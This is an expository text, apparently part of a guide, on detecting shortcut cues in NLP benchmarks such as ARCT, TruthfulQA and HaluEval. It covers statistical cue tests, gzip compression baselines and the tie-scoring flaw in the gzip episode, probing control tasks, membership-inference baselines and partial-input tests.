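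Some versions ended with "X thinks the book is in the..." and others with "X goes to get the book from the...". The word "thinks" made a large difference, improving answers to false-belief stories and harming answers to true-belief stories. This is plausibly because people tend to say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" when they are unsure whether it is true or know it is false, and otherwise say that Alex knows. So "thinks" hints at a mistake in ordinary language as well as in tests. Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that the word affects human answers in a similar way, and they caution that its influence does not rule out genuine reasoning about beliefs. The word could override a capability that a model does have.

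Asking about beliefs directly can also make a model look better than it is. SimpleToM, a benchmark of 1,147 short stories, asks whether a character is likely to know some fact and then what the character will do next. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that the benchmark's developers found frontier models scored over 95% on the first question and below 50% on the second. The second question has two options, so the models did worse than random guessing. They tended to predict that characters would act on information the characters did not have. The stories are built around facts the character doesn't know, so a model may be able to get the first question right by habitually answering "no".

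### The word "not" in an argument test

In the Sally stories, the cue comes from the plot. It can also come from a single common word. The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, or ARCT, gives a claim and a reason, and asks which of two further statements connects them. One item, slightly reworded, reads:

One test question gives the claim "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason "Nobody is forced to use Google." The possible answers are "other search engines don't redirect to Google" and "all other search engines redirect to Google."

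The first answer is correct because people can avoid Google only if the other search engines do not send them back to it. Choosing it seems to require knowing something about search engines and monopolies. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) were therefore surprised that BERT, the language model that did badly on HANS, scored 77% in its best run. People without training on the task averaged about 80%.

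Niven and Kao looked for words that appeared in one of the two answers but not the other. The strongest single cue was "not". It separated the two answers in 64% of the items, and in those items the answer with "not" was correct 61% of the time. A program that picks that answer and otherwise guesses would score

0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 57%.

That is better than chance but well below 77%. On the test data, "not" was right only 52% of the time, so the rule is almost useless there. "Not" alone can't account for BERT's score, and Niven and Kao don't say it does. They found other cues, including "is", "do", "are" and pairs such as "will not". BERT relied less on the strongest cue word than simpler models did, which suggests that it had learned when to ignore "not" and use other information.

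To measure the combined effect of the cues, Niven and Kao trained BERT on the two possible answers alone, without the claim or the reason. Its best run reached 71%, six points below the best run with the full input. Adding back the reason gained four points and adding back the claim gained two, which Niven and Kao summed to explain the gap. But that sum uses only the best of 20 runs in each case, and the medians don't follow the same pattern: 71% with the full input, 67.5% with the answers alone, and only 57% with the answers and the reason.

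A second version of the test gives better evidence. For each item, Niven and Kao added a copy with the opposite claim, such as "Google is a harmful monopoly", which makes the other answer correct. The possible answers are the same in both, so any cue in their wording points to the right one exactly half the time. BERT, still trained on the original items, scored 53% in its best run and 50% on average. Its apparent success on the first version had not depended on how the answers related to the claim. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension", which is fair for a BERT trained on these 1,210 examples.

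### A test for a single cue

With a small benchmark, a word can line up with the correct answers by luck. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard statistical test to tell such accidents from real cues:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of items that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those items with a particular label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word is uninformative. The statistic z is the distance between p̂ and p₀ in standard errors.

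Suppose a word occurs in 200 items and 61% of these have the label "true", where 50% would be expected. Then

z = (0.61 − 0.50) / √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.11 / 0.0354 ≈ 3.1.

An uninformative word would reach a value this high about once in a thousand times. That is convincing if somebody suspected the word beforehand, but much less so if they found it by searching the whole vocabulary. SNLI, an inference benchmark that Gardner and colleagues examined, contains about 28,000 different words. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching 3.1, about 28 would reach it by luck.

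Gardner and colleagues correct for this by dividing the acceptable error rate, which they set at 1%, by the number of words. For 28,000 words, this raises the threshold for z to about 5, so a word with 61% in 200 items no longer counts, while one with 61% in 510 items just passes. In the training data for ARCT, "not" appears in only one of the two answers in about 800 items, and that answer is right in 65% of them. This gives a z of about 8.5, which would remain significant under any reasonable correction.

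A high z shows that a cue exists, but the cue may be weak. A word that appears in 100,000 items and matches the label 51% of the time has a z of 6.3, yet using it to predict the label is only one percentage point more accurate than guessing. Weak cues can still influence a model. In SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found many more of them than earlier searches had, including common words such as "for", "to" and "near". They then gave single words on their own to a model trained on SNLI. On average, the model's confidence in the matching label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with a high z than for words with a low z.

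Collecting more data from the same source does not weaken the pattern. Gardner and colleagues model a biased question writer as someone who starts with balanced items and discards a fraction r of those in which the word appears with the "wrong" label. In the remaining items, the word matches the favored label with probability 1/(2 − r). This probability reaches 61% when the writer discards only 36% of the items that go against the pattern. If the writer produces ten times as many items in the same way, the share stays at 61% and z roughly triples.

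The test is based on the premise that no single word should predict the answer, which is not always reasonable. "Amazing" really is more common in favorable film reviews, and a program that sorts reviews for a cinema should probably use it. Gardner and colleagues accept this but argue that a test of language understanding is different, because a competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a scathing review. Whether the word counts as a surface cue therefore depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure.

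Testing words one at a time also misses cues that depend on how words combine. In the Sally stories with an early return, "left" and "returned" can appear in both the false-belief and the true-belief versions, and the answer depends on their order relative to "moved". A program that counts words would miss that rule too.

### Combining words across nineteen benchmarks

Many weak cues can add up to a strong prediction. Pacchiardi and colleagues tested this on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks covering subjects from moral judgment and metaphor to law and spatial reasoning. They used logistic regression, which gives each word a positive or negative weight for each possible answer and adds up the weights of the words in the item. The program learns the weights from some items and then predicts the answers to others.

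They tried thirteen ways of describing each item. Twelve used single words, alone or with adjacent pairs, and differed in details such as whether each word was counted or only marked as present. The thirteenth used measures of readability and vocabulary variety instead of the words themselves. For each benchmark, they chose the description that worked best on a separate set of items, then measured its performance on the test items.

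On nine of the 19 benchmarks, Cohen's kappa was above 0.2, the paper's threshold for a small but detectable agreement with the answer key. That corresponds to 60% accuracy when there are two possible answers. The most predictable benchmarks were Corporate Lobbying, which covers law, and SpaceNLI, which tests reasoning about space. Both had kappas above 0.6, which means accuracy above 80% on Corporate Lobbying, with two possible answers, and above 73% on SpaceNLI, with three. The best description for Corporate Lobbying used only single words. A program that adds up word weights cannot work out where one object is in relation to another, yet it reached this accuracy on SpaceNLI, so most of that benchmark can be solved without spatial reasoning.

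On some of the other benchmarks, kappa was close to zero or negative. Language models' scores covered a similar range on the predictable and less predictable benchmarks, so the predictable ones were not simply the easy ones.

The program learned its weights from items with known answers, an advantage that a tested language model may lack. Its score shows that the cues exist, but a language model would have to pick them up elsewhere, for instance from leaked items, similar training questions, or ordinary text with the same word patterns. Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for signs that language models had picked up the cues, but did not investigate where they might have done so.

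The study compared the accuracy of 44 language models from eleven developers on the items that the word-counting program got right and on those it got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the items the program got right, but after correction for the number of comparisons, the p-values for these four developers lay between 0.05 and 0.1, above the usual 5% threshold. The evidence for such a difference was weaker for Anthropic and Aleph Alpha, and there was little or none for the other five developers, most of which had only two models in the study.

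Another reason Pacchiardi and colleagues call these results inconclusive is that the items the program predicts correctly might just be easier. A model that has the capability would then also do better on them. To settle this, someone would have to change the cues and see whether the models' answers change, as Niven and Kao did for BERT.

### TruthfulQA and its revision

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, and developers have widely used it to measure truthfulness. It has been criticized and repaired several times, and each round revealed a different shortcut. In the original multiple-choice format, each question has one correct answer and several wrong ones. Many of the wrong answers are near-copies of each other because they began as reference answers for grading free-form replies.

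Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja noticed that this allowed two tricks familiar from multiple-choice exams. The first is to discard any answer that implies another, since only one can be correct. Suppose the options are that Jesus turned water into wine, that miracles can turn water into wine, that water can be turned into wine, and that it cannot. If either of the first two were right, the third would be right as well, so both can be discarded. The second trick is to pick the odd one out, which here is the option that water cannot be turned into wine.

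Turner worked through 256 questions by hand. Random guessing would get 22.4% of them right, and always picking the odd one out would get 73%. A decision tree that applies both tricks and then guesses from whichever leaves fewer options would reach 79.6% without looking at the questions. That figure is theoretical and may be slightly too high because of a logical flaw in the labeling, which Alex Cloud pointed out to Turner. A working version, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro to spot the implications and the odd ones out, scored 66.6%. Unlike a keyword rule, this baseline requires skill with language, but it doesn't require knowing whether the answers are true.

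In January 2025, TruthfulQA's developers released a version with two options per question, one correct and one incorrect, so neither could be the odd one out. They hand-picked wrong answers that expressed the relevant misconception and, where possible, matched the correct answer in format and length. They also defended the older results, reasoning that if the extra options had given the answers away, capable models should have scored higher with more options, yet nearly all models scored higher with two. This argument is weaker than it sounds because guessing gets 50% with two options and about 22% with the original set, so a model could gain something from the tricks and still score higher on the new version.

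The revision removed the odd one out but left differences in style between correct and incorrect answers. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, measured these with a logistic regression on six features of the answer text:

- the number of negative words, such as "no" and "not"
- whether the answer begins with a negation
- how often it hedges
- its length in words
- the average length of its words
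- how varied its vocabulary is

The 790 pairs in the revised version give 1,580 answers, half of them correct. The classifier labels each answer separately and never sees the question. Namjoo and colleagues trained it on four fifths of the pairs at a time and tested it on the rest. It labeled 68.9% of the answers correctly. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, was 0.715, compared with 0.5 for chance.

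Most of this comes from negation. Without the two negation features, the AUC falls to 0.592. "No" appears in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, "not" in 96 and 38, and "nothing" in 61 and 0. In the test for a single cue, "no" has a z of about 9.3. That value is approximate because the two answers in a pair are not independent, but it is far too high to be due to chance.

Namjoo and colleagues point out a legitimate reason for the pattern. The questions are about misconceptions, and the truthful reply to a misconception is often "no". If someone asks what happens when you break a mirror, "nothing" is a good answer. A system that has learned to doubt folklore will use such words for the right reasons. But a system that denies everything will get credit on the same items, and the benchmark has too few questions about surprising truths to tell the two apart.

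The 68.9% is not comparable with a language model's score on TruthfulQA. A tested model usually reads the question and chooses between the two answers, while the classifier judges one answer at a time after training on other items from the benchmark. Namjoo and colleagues mention that their figure is slightly higher than the top score on one public leaderboard, but that the two measure different things. The audit shows how much the style of the answers reveals about their correctness, but not that any model on the leaderboard got its score by using style.

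Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the negation, hedging and length typical of a true one. They then checked the answers themselves. The six-feature classifier chose the false answer every time. On another 131 pairs, written without any instruction to favor or avoid these features, it chose correctly 59.5% of the time, so the same cues have some predictive value outside TruthfulQA. To repair the benchmark, they removed the pairs with the strongest cues, which left 476. A small language model trained on the answer options alone does even better than the six-feature classifier.

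### Wrong answers that are too long

Namjoo and colleagues ran the same six features on thirteen other benchmarks. They compared the results by AUC rather than accuracy because some benchmarks have many more answers of one kind than the other. On those benchmarks, a program that always gives the more common label would get a high accuracy without detecting anything.

| Benchmark | What it tests | AUC |
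|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Spotting made-up answers | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Spotting made-up medical answers | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA, two options | Avoiding misconceptions | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Inference between sentences | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Inference between sentences | 0.591 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 0.525 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 0.509 |

Answer length is a very simple cue in HaluEval QA, where correct answers average 2.3 words and made-up answers average 11.2. Turner and Kurzeja found that a rule that marks any answer longer than 27 characters as made up gets 93.3% of the items right. GPT-3.5, which they list for comparison, got 62.6%. A model that judged answers on their content could easily score lower on this benchmark than a program that measures their length.

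MedHallu pairs conclusions from medical papers with false ones that a language model wrote. Length also helps tell them apart, but by itself it gives an AUC of only 0.710, so the false conclusions must differ from the real ones in other ways. TruthfulQA has the same problem even though people wrote its questions and answers.

Such cues can also spread when one benchmark reuses another's items. HaluBench, a later collection for the same purpose, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 items directly from HaluEval QA, and the six features reach an AUC of 0.971 on those items.

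## Compression as a baseline

A keyword rule requires someone to think of the keyword, and a word-counting program can only use cues in single words or short phrases. A file-compression program such as gzip has neither limit because it finds the strings of characters that two texts share, including words, parts of words and long phrases with their punctuation. To label a new text, a compression baseline compresses it together with labeled examples and picks the label of the examples that most reduce its compressed size. gzip contains no information about beliefs, law or medicine, so if this baseline scores well on a benchmark, matching strings is enough to answer many of the items.

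### How gzip measures similarity

gzip reads a text from left to right and keeps the last 32 kilobytes in view. If the next few characters have already occurred in that window, gzip stores two numbers in their place: how far back the earlier copy starts and how long it is. A second step then gives the most common symbols the shortest codes.

Suppose a file contains "Sally puts her ball in the basket and leaves the room", followed by "Sally puts her book in the drawer and leaves the room". For the second sentence, gzip can copy "Sally puts her b", "in the" and "and leaves the room" from the first, and store only "ook" and "drawer" as new text. It could copy much less if the second sentence were about tax law. Two similar texts therefore take up less space when compressed together than two unrelated ones.

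Compression may save only a few more bytes on related sentences than on unrelated ones. The blogger bazingagin gives an example in *gzip+kNN*. "The latest tiny flying robot has been unveiled in US" and a sentence about a gold medal in swimming each compress to 72 bytes. When each is appended to "US's Stark Industries has developed a 12-gram flying microrobot", the combined text compresses to 122 bytes with the robot sentence and 130 with the swimming one. The eight-byte difference comes from strings the two robot sentences share, such as "flying", "robot" and "has", not from their shared topic of technology.

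The normalized compression distance, or NCD, turns these lengths into a measure of how different two texts are. Write C(x) for the compressed length of x in bytes, and xy for the two texts joined together. Let S be the smaller of the two separate lengths, C(x) and C(y), and L the larger. Then

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − S] / L

If y is the text with the larger compressed length, the numerator is the number of extra bytes that y costs once the compressor has seen x, and the denominator is what y costs alone. A value near 0 means that x supplies almost everything in y, and a value near 1 means that x is no help. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, illustrate this with three short strings:

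| String | Bytes alone | Bytes joined to x | NCD from x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = ababa | 4 | | |
| y = babab | 4 | 5 | (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25 |
| z = abcefg | 5 | 8 | (8 − 4)/5 = 0.80 |

These byte counts are simplified. Real gzip adds 18 bytes of bookkeeping to every file, which makes short texts look more alike than they are. If two unrelated texts each compress to 20 bytes plus the bookkeeping, their distance should be 1 but comes out as (58 − 38)/38, or about 0.53.

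The NCD also depends on which text comes first. Meyers, MacSween and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny, Hardware-Independent, Compression-based Classification*, show that with gzip the distance from "AA" to "BAA" is 0.13, but the distance from "BAA" to "AA" is 0.04. In the second order, all the As are next to each other, so gzip can store them as a repeat. One remedy they propose is to average the two distances.

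### From distances to labels

The usual way to classify with these distances is the nearest-neighbor method:

1. Compress the new text and every labeled example separately, and record the lengths.
2. Join the new text to each example in turn, compress the result and calculate the NCD.
3. Sort the examples by distance and keep the k nearest.
4. Give the new text the most common label among those k.

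The method needs no training, and the version that Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023) published in *"Low-Resource" Text Classification* is 14 lines of Python. It is slow, though, because each new text has to be compressed together with every labeled example. On a Yahoo Answers dataset with 1.4 million labeled examples, computing the distances took six days on an eight-core processor.

For the Sally stories, the labels would be "original container" and "new container". Stories in which Anne moves the ball just after Sally leaves share a long string, something like "leaves the room. Anne moves the", which is missing from stories in which Sally comes back before the move. So gzip can pick up some cues in the order of events that a program counting single words would miss.

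A second method doesn't use neighbors. For each label, it joins all the examples with that label into one long text B. It then calculates C(Bx) − C(B), the number of bytes that a new text x adds to the compressed size of B, and chooses the label with the smallest increase. The idea comes from information theory, where an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p. The label with the smallest increase is therefore the one under which x is most probable, by the compressor's estimate.

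This method needs only one compression per label for each new text, but gzip can only use the previous 32 kilobytes. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the nearest-neighbor method, using 100 examples per label. On Sogou, a collection of long Chinese news articles, choosing the label with the smallest increase in compressed size was 74.1% accurate, while the nearest-neighbor method was 86.2% accurate. A Sogou article can take up 11 kilobytes, and at that length gzip can use only about three of a label's 100 examples. On Yahoo Answers, the one-compression-per-label method did better, with 40.8% accuracy against 35.2%. However, the nearest-neighbor figures are too high because of how Jiang and colleagues handled ties.

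### The gzip episode

Jiang and colleagues tested the nearest-neighbor method on twelve collections of texts, mostly sorted by topic. Five were unlike anything in BERT's training data: news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili, short Filipino texts from a project on dengue fever, and the Chinese news, transcribed into Latin letters. gzip beat BERT on all five. On Kinyarwanda news, it got 89.1% right and BERT 83.8%. A few lines of code had beaten a network with 109 million parameters, and the result attracted a lot of attention. The code collected more than 1,500 stars on GitHub in a few days, according to *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification* (Opitz, 2023).

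The result depended on an unusual way of scoring. Jiang and colleagues used the two nearest examples (k = 2). If their labels differ, the vote is tied and the method has no answer, but the code counted a tie as correct if either label was right. BERT gives a single answer, so it didn't have this advantage. Ken Schutte raised the problem in a blog post, according to Sinai (2023) in *gzip knn*.

The effect is large when there are few labels. On a two-choice probe set with balanced answers, two examples picked at random will include the right label 75% of the time, so a method with no information would score 75% under this rule.

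Opitz also found that the Filipino collection's training and test data seemed to be identical, presumably because of a loading error. If so, the nearest neighbor of each test text was the text itself, with the correct label attached, and gzip's 99.8% and BERT's 97.9% on this collection mean very little.

Opitz reran the comparison without the Filipino data and with fair ties. If a method breaks ties at random, its expected accuracy with k = 2 is halfway between the score when every tie goes its way and the score when none does. He also added two methods that use whole words. The first, word overlap, is a nearest-neighbor method with a simpler distance:

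distance = 1 − (distinct words in both texts) / (distinct words in either text)

The second is a trained word-count classifier of the kind that Pacchiardi and colleagues used. It discounts words that occur in many texts. These are the mean accuracies over the seven remaining collections:

| Method | Either label counts | Fair ties | Single nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 0.820 | 0.730 | 0.754 |
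| Word overlap | 0.835 | 0.744 | 0.765 |

| Trained method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word-count classifier | 0.878 |
| BERT | 0.881 |

gzip loses nine points when ties are fair. From this one can work out how often the rule applied: with every tie counted as wrong, the mean would be another nine points lower, at 0.640, so on 18% of the test texts exactly one of the two neighbors had the right label.

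Word overlap does slightly better than gzip under each scoring rule and is far faster. With 100 examples per label on DBpedia, a collection of short encyclopedia entries, gzip took almost 16 hours and word overlap took about five minutes.

The trained word-count classifier is the more informative comparison. It nearly matches BERT on average and beats it on all three African-language collections, by five points on Kinyarwanda, so beating BERT on these texts was not much of an achievement. Jiang and colleagues tested a classifier of this kind on the seven more familiar collections, where it scored 82.7% on newsgroup posts and gzip scored 68.5%. They left it out of the table for the five unfamiliar collections, where they made their strongest claim.

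bazingagin, who is one of the paper's authors, replied five months after publication that gzip with nearest neighbors was "overhyped", though the theory behind it was not. The reply points out that the scoring was no bug, since an appendix to the paper says that it reports the "maximum possible accuracy". The authors had wanted stable figures, and breaking ties at random would have meant 425 experiments with few examples instead of 85. But Opitz's averaging gives the expected score without any extra runs. bazingagin does concede that comparing only gzip's upper bound with other methods was unfair. With random ties and all the training data, gzip came first on only one of the five unfamiliar collections, the Chinese news.

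According to the reply, gzip still wins on four of the five datasets when there are only five examples per label. Opitz's figures don't quite agree. On Kirundi news, he found that BERT scored 38.6%, ahead of gzip, which scored 27.7% with fair ties or 35.0% with the single nearest example. The word-count classifier beat both with 59.6%, but the reply does not discuss such classifiers.

### What the score says about a benchmark

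A high compression score means that test items share strings with labeled examples that have the same answer. For sorting news by topic, shared strings are legitimate evidence, because articles about football contain the word "goal". But for a benchmark of reasoning about beliefs, the same score would mean that much of the benchmark can be solved without such reasoning. It could also mean that the test items are near-copies of the examples, so it matters how the two were separated.

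gzip does not need to know what the units of a text are, and this is its main advantage over counting words. In the 2026 survey, Hurwitz and colleagues compared the best compression method they tried with the best of several conventional classifiers. On English news with 1,000 examples, the conventional ones were slightly ahead, with 81.6% against 80.0%. On malicious Android programs, where there are no obvious words to count, compression got 80.7% and the conventional classifiers 68.3%. A compression baseline is therefore most useful on items that contain code, unusual formatting or a language that nobody on the team can read.

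A low gzip score is only weak evidence that a dataset lacks usable cues. Opitz tried gzip on tweets that were half positive and half negative in sentiment, so guessing would get 50%. Gzip scored 50.2% with five labeled examples per class and 55.7% at the largest setting, "1000-shot". Opitz does not define a shot, but in Jiang and colleagues' paper it means one example per class. The trained word-count classifier got 69.2% at the same setting, so the tweets contained usable cues, most of which gzip missed.

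Gzip can miss cues carried by a single word because it weighs a string by the bytes it saves. A compressor treats "I love my new phone" and "I hate my new phone" as almost the same text, whereas a trained classifier can learn to give "love" and "hate" large weights and ignore the rest. The word "not", a strong cue in some argument and truthfulness tests, saves only a few bytes. Normalized compression distance (NCD) can also miss answer length, because its formula largely divides length out. A rule based only on length solved most of HaluEval QA, so length is worth testing separately, as Jiang and colleagues did for topic classification. Length alone got 27.5% on their four-way English news collection, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

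Contrast pairs can push gzip's score below chance. Two Sally stories that differ only in whether she watches through a window would be each other's nearest neighbors, but they have opposite answers. If one is among the examples and the other is a test item, gzip will get it wrong. The low score would come from the pairing, and the benchmark could still contain many cues.

The way items are joined can also hide information. In the survey, compression classified 27% of a set of handwritten digits correctly with the image files joined end to end, and 85% of the same set with the images added together pixel by pixel.

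### Better compressors can classify worse

Ideally, a text's compressed length would be its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce it. No program can calculate this in general, but real compressors approximate it from above. In theory, the compressors that get closest should give better distances and therefore classify best.

Better compressors are often not better classifiers. Jiang and colleagues found that bz2 compresses English news to 2.57 bits per character and gzip only to 3.38, yet bz2 was the worst classifier on two of three collections. They suspect this is because bz2 rearranges characters before compressing them.

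Language models are a more extreme case. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to compress text, with fewer bits for words the model rated as likely. *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification* (Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff, 2024) tested this method with a small model, RWKV 169M. It reduced texts from both AG News, the English collection with four categories, and DBpedia to about 25% of their original size, not counting the model. gzip reduced them to 79% and 82%. The language model classified better than gzip on AG News and worse on DBpedia, although it compressed both equally well. Two other small models, GPT-2 and OPT, showed the same pattern. The compressor lzma made these short texts longer but still classified them about as well as gzip did.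 The test sets had only 100 texts per run, so small differences between methods mean little.

Rewriting the formula helps to explain these results:

NCD(x, y) = 1 − [C(x) + C(y) − C(xy)] / L

The bracket is the number of bytes saved by compressing the two texts together, and L is again the larger of the two separate lengths. To classify well, a compressor has to save more on texts with the same label than on texts with different labels, and how small it makes each text is a separate matter. Here is an invented example:

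| Compressor | Each text alone | Saving, same label | Saving, different label | The two distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 100 bytes | 20 bytes | 5 bytes | 0.80 and 0.95 |
| Powerful | 30 bytes | 3 bytes | 3 bytes | 0.90 and 0.90 |

The powerful compressor needs less than a third of the space but fails to distinguish the labels. This could happen with a language model because it assigns high probability to common phrases before processing the first text, so that text adds little information. The survey suggests another explanation: two unrelated texts joined together are unlike anything in the model's training data, which makes its predictions worse.

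Gzip is useful as a baseline because it lacks the capability being tested. A language model would be a poor choice even if it classified better, because it may have some of that capability. A high score would then be as hard to interpret as the scores the baseline is supposed to check.

### Description length and control tasks

The same doubt about high accuracy applies when researchers study a model's internal states. To test whether a language model represents parts of speech, for example, they record these states as it reads and train a small classifier to predict noun, verb and so on from them. This classifier is called a probe, but is unrelated to a probe set of items. If it reaches 97% accuracy, the states might represent parts of speech clearly, or the classifier might have learned the task itself by memorizing which words are nouns.

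Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separated the two with a task that has nothing to learn except the words. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "ball" might get tag 7 wherever it occurs. A classifier can do well on this control task only by memorizing. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

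A linear classifier and a larger neural one, both applied to the language model ELMo's representations, identified about 97% of parts of speech correctly. On random tags, the linear classifier got about 71% right and the neural one about 93%. The neural classifier's 97% is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since it did almost as well on random tags.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with description length, the number of bits one person needs to send the labels to another when both have the model's internal states. One of their two methods sends the labels in blocks. Each label in the first block takes log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Both people then train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block, where a label takes −log₂ p bits if the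 classifier gave it probability p. They retrain after every block, and the description length is the total number of bits across all blocks.

With two possible labels and 1,000 items, sending the labels without a classifier takes 1,000 bits. Suppose a classifier needs only 100 examples before it gives every correct label a probability of 90%. The first 100 labels take 100 bits and the other 900 take 0.152 bits each, for a total of 237. Another classifier might need 800 examples to reach the same level, for a total of 830. Both end with the same accuracy, but the labels were much easier to extract in the first case.

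Voita and Titov found that random tags needed much longer codes than real part-of-speech tags, even where a classifier's accuracy on the two was similar. Code length also varied less than accuracy with the classifier's size and settings. The measure follows the same principle as choosing the label that gzip compresses into the fewest extra bytes. Hurwitz and colleagues give the general rule in their survey: prefer the explanation that takes the fewest bits, counting both the explanation and the data encoded with its help. A short code shows only that the information is easy to read off the internal states, not that the model uses it.

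### Was this text in the training data?

Compression is also used in membership inference, which tests whether a model saw a particular text in training. Such a test could reveal that a benchmark's items had leaked. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text, on the assumption that models predict familiar texts better. But some texts are easy for any model to predict, such as a page that repeats the same line. The zlib score corrects for this by dividing the model's prediction error by the text's length after compression with zlib, which uses the same algorithm as gzip. A low score means that the model predicts the text better than the text's repetitions can explain.

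To check whether a method like this works, researchers need some texts that they know were in the training data and others that they know were not. One popular set, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as the first group and pages from after the start of 2023 as the second. The two groups also differ in content, since only the second can mention things that happened in 2023.

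Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to tell the groups apart without consulting any model. They used three kinds of blind baseline:

- find all the dates in a text, and guess that it was in the training data if none is too recent
- train a word-count classifier on 80% of the texts and test it on the rest
- search for rare words and phrases that occur almost only in the training texts

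On WikiMIA, the best published method identified 43.2% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. At the same error rate, checking dates identified 52.3% and counting words identified 94.7%. Blind baselines beat the best published result on all eight sets that Das and colleagues examined, though on some by only a fraction of a point. One set compared scientific papers from February and March 2023 to keep the groups as similar as possible, but the March papers were still about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a phrase from a conference template.

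Das and colleagues conclude that the existing evaluations provide no evidence about whether a model leaks its training data. The blind word counters had an advantage because they learned from labeled texts of both groups, which the published methods may not have had. The word counters' success doesn't prove that the published methods relied on dates or vocabulary, but it means that a good score on these sets can't show that a method detects membership.

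A cleaner comparison became possible with models whose developers publish the training data, its order, and copies of the model saved during training. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a copy of a model from Pythia, a family of open models, saved shortly before the end of its first pass through the data. It compared texts the model had already been trained on with texts still to come. The developers had shuffled the data beforehand, so the two groups should not differ in any other way.

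On this split, the blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, about the same as guessing. The zlib score did no better, with an AUC of 0.499 or 0.500 for all five sizes of Pythia, and none of the other five methods was reliably above chance. With 1,000 test texts in each group, the standard error was about 0.013, so the test could have missed a very weak signal. Membership can sometimes be detected. Wang and colleagues mention a method that has succeeded by training many additional models for comparison, which takes much more computation, and earlier work had some success on particular kinds of text, such as computer code. But a low zlib score is not proof that a benchmark has leaked.

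### Running the baseline on a probe set

A compression baseline runs in seconds on a probe set of eighty Sally stories. Most of the work is preparing the data and checking for the mistakes made in the gzip episode.

1. **Look for duplicates.** Calculate the NCD between all pairs of items and read the closest pairs. Remove exact copies, and treat near-copies as belonging to the same template.

2. **Split by template.** Put all stories made from one template on the same side of the split, and keep the two members of a contrast pair together. Let each template take a turn as the test set, so that every item gets a prediction. Then repeat the whole exercise with a random split. If gzip scores 90% on the random split and 50% with the templates apart, it was recognizing templates. Das and colleagues made a similar check on a set of book excerpts: their word counter's AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803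 when no author appeared on both sides.

3. **Calculate the distances in both orders and average them.** Make sure that two joined items fit into gzip's 32 kilobytes. Also run the cheapest-label method, with about the same amount of text for each label.

4. **Score ties fairly.** Use the single nearest example, or an odd number of neighbors if there are two labels. Ties can still occur, because compressed lengths are whole numbers of bytes and short items often end up at exactly the same distance. Code that simply takes the first example in the file will then favor whichever label comes first. If several labels are tied and one is correct, give the item a score of one divided by the number of tied labels.

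5. **Run the baseline on random labels.** First shuffle the labels of all the items. With two balanced labels the score should be near 50%, and a score near 75% would point to the tie-breaking error. Then give each distinct text a random label and use the same label for every copy of it, much as Hewitt and Liang did with words. A score clearly above chance now means that copies have ended up on both sides of the split.

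6. **Compare with words and length.** Run word overlap and a trained word-count classifier on the same splits, along with a rule that sees only the length. Opitz's overlap program drops words of three letters or fewer, which hardly matters for news topics but would remove "not" and "no" from a probe set, so keep the short words in. If word overlap matches gzip, shared vocabulary is probably enough to explain the score. If gzip does clearly better, look for longer strings, such as a fixed order of events or a habit of punctuation.

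7. **Report the margin of error.** With eighty items and a score near 50%, it is about 11 percentage points either way, and more if stories from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. A gzip score of 58% on such a set would be no reason to rewrite it, while one of 80% would be a reason to read the stories again and find out which strings gave the answers away.

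## Testing with the question or the image hidden

Another way to test a benchmark for shortcuts is a partial-input baseline, which hides part of every item and measures how well a system still does. If the task needs the hidden part, accuracy should drop to chance, and anything above chance comes from the part that is still visible. The system can be far more capable than gzip, because the test works by withholding evidence.

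With the Sally story hidden, for example, only the question and the two answers remain: "Where will Sally look for her ball? In the basket; in the box." Nobody can work out the correct answer from these, so accuracy on a balanced set should be about 50%. If a program gets 80%, something in the questions or answers must be helping it. Perhaps the writer usually put the correct answer first.

Hiding a necessary input sets c, the share of items solved with the capability, to zero in the formula for aggregate accuracy. The remaining accuracy, s·h + (1 − s)·g, depends only on cues and luck. Systems A and B both scored 74% on the full items. When part of each item is hidden, A still scores 74% if its cue is in the visible part, while B drops to 50%.

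A researcher can train a classifier on items with the question or image hidden, using the correct answers as labels. As with the word-counting programs, a high score shows that the visible part of an item predicts its answer, but not that other systems have learned to use this pattern.

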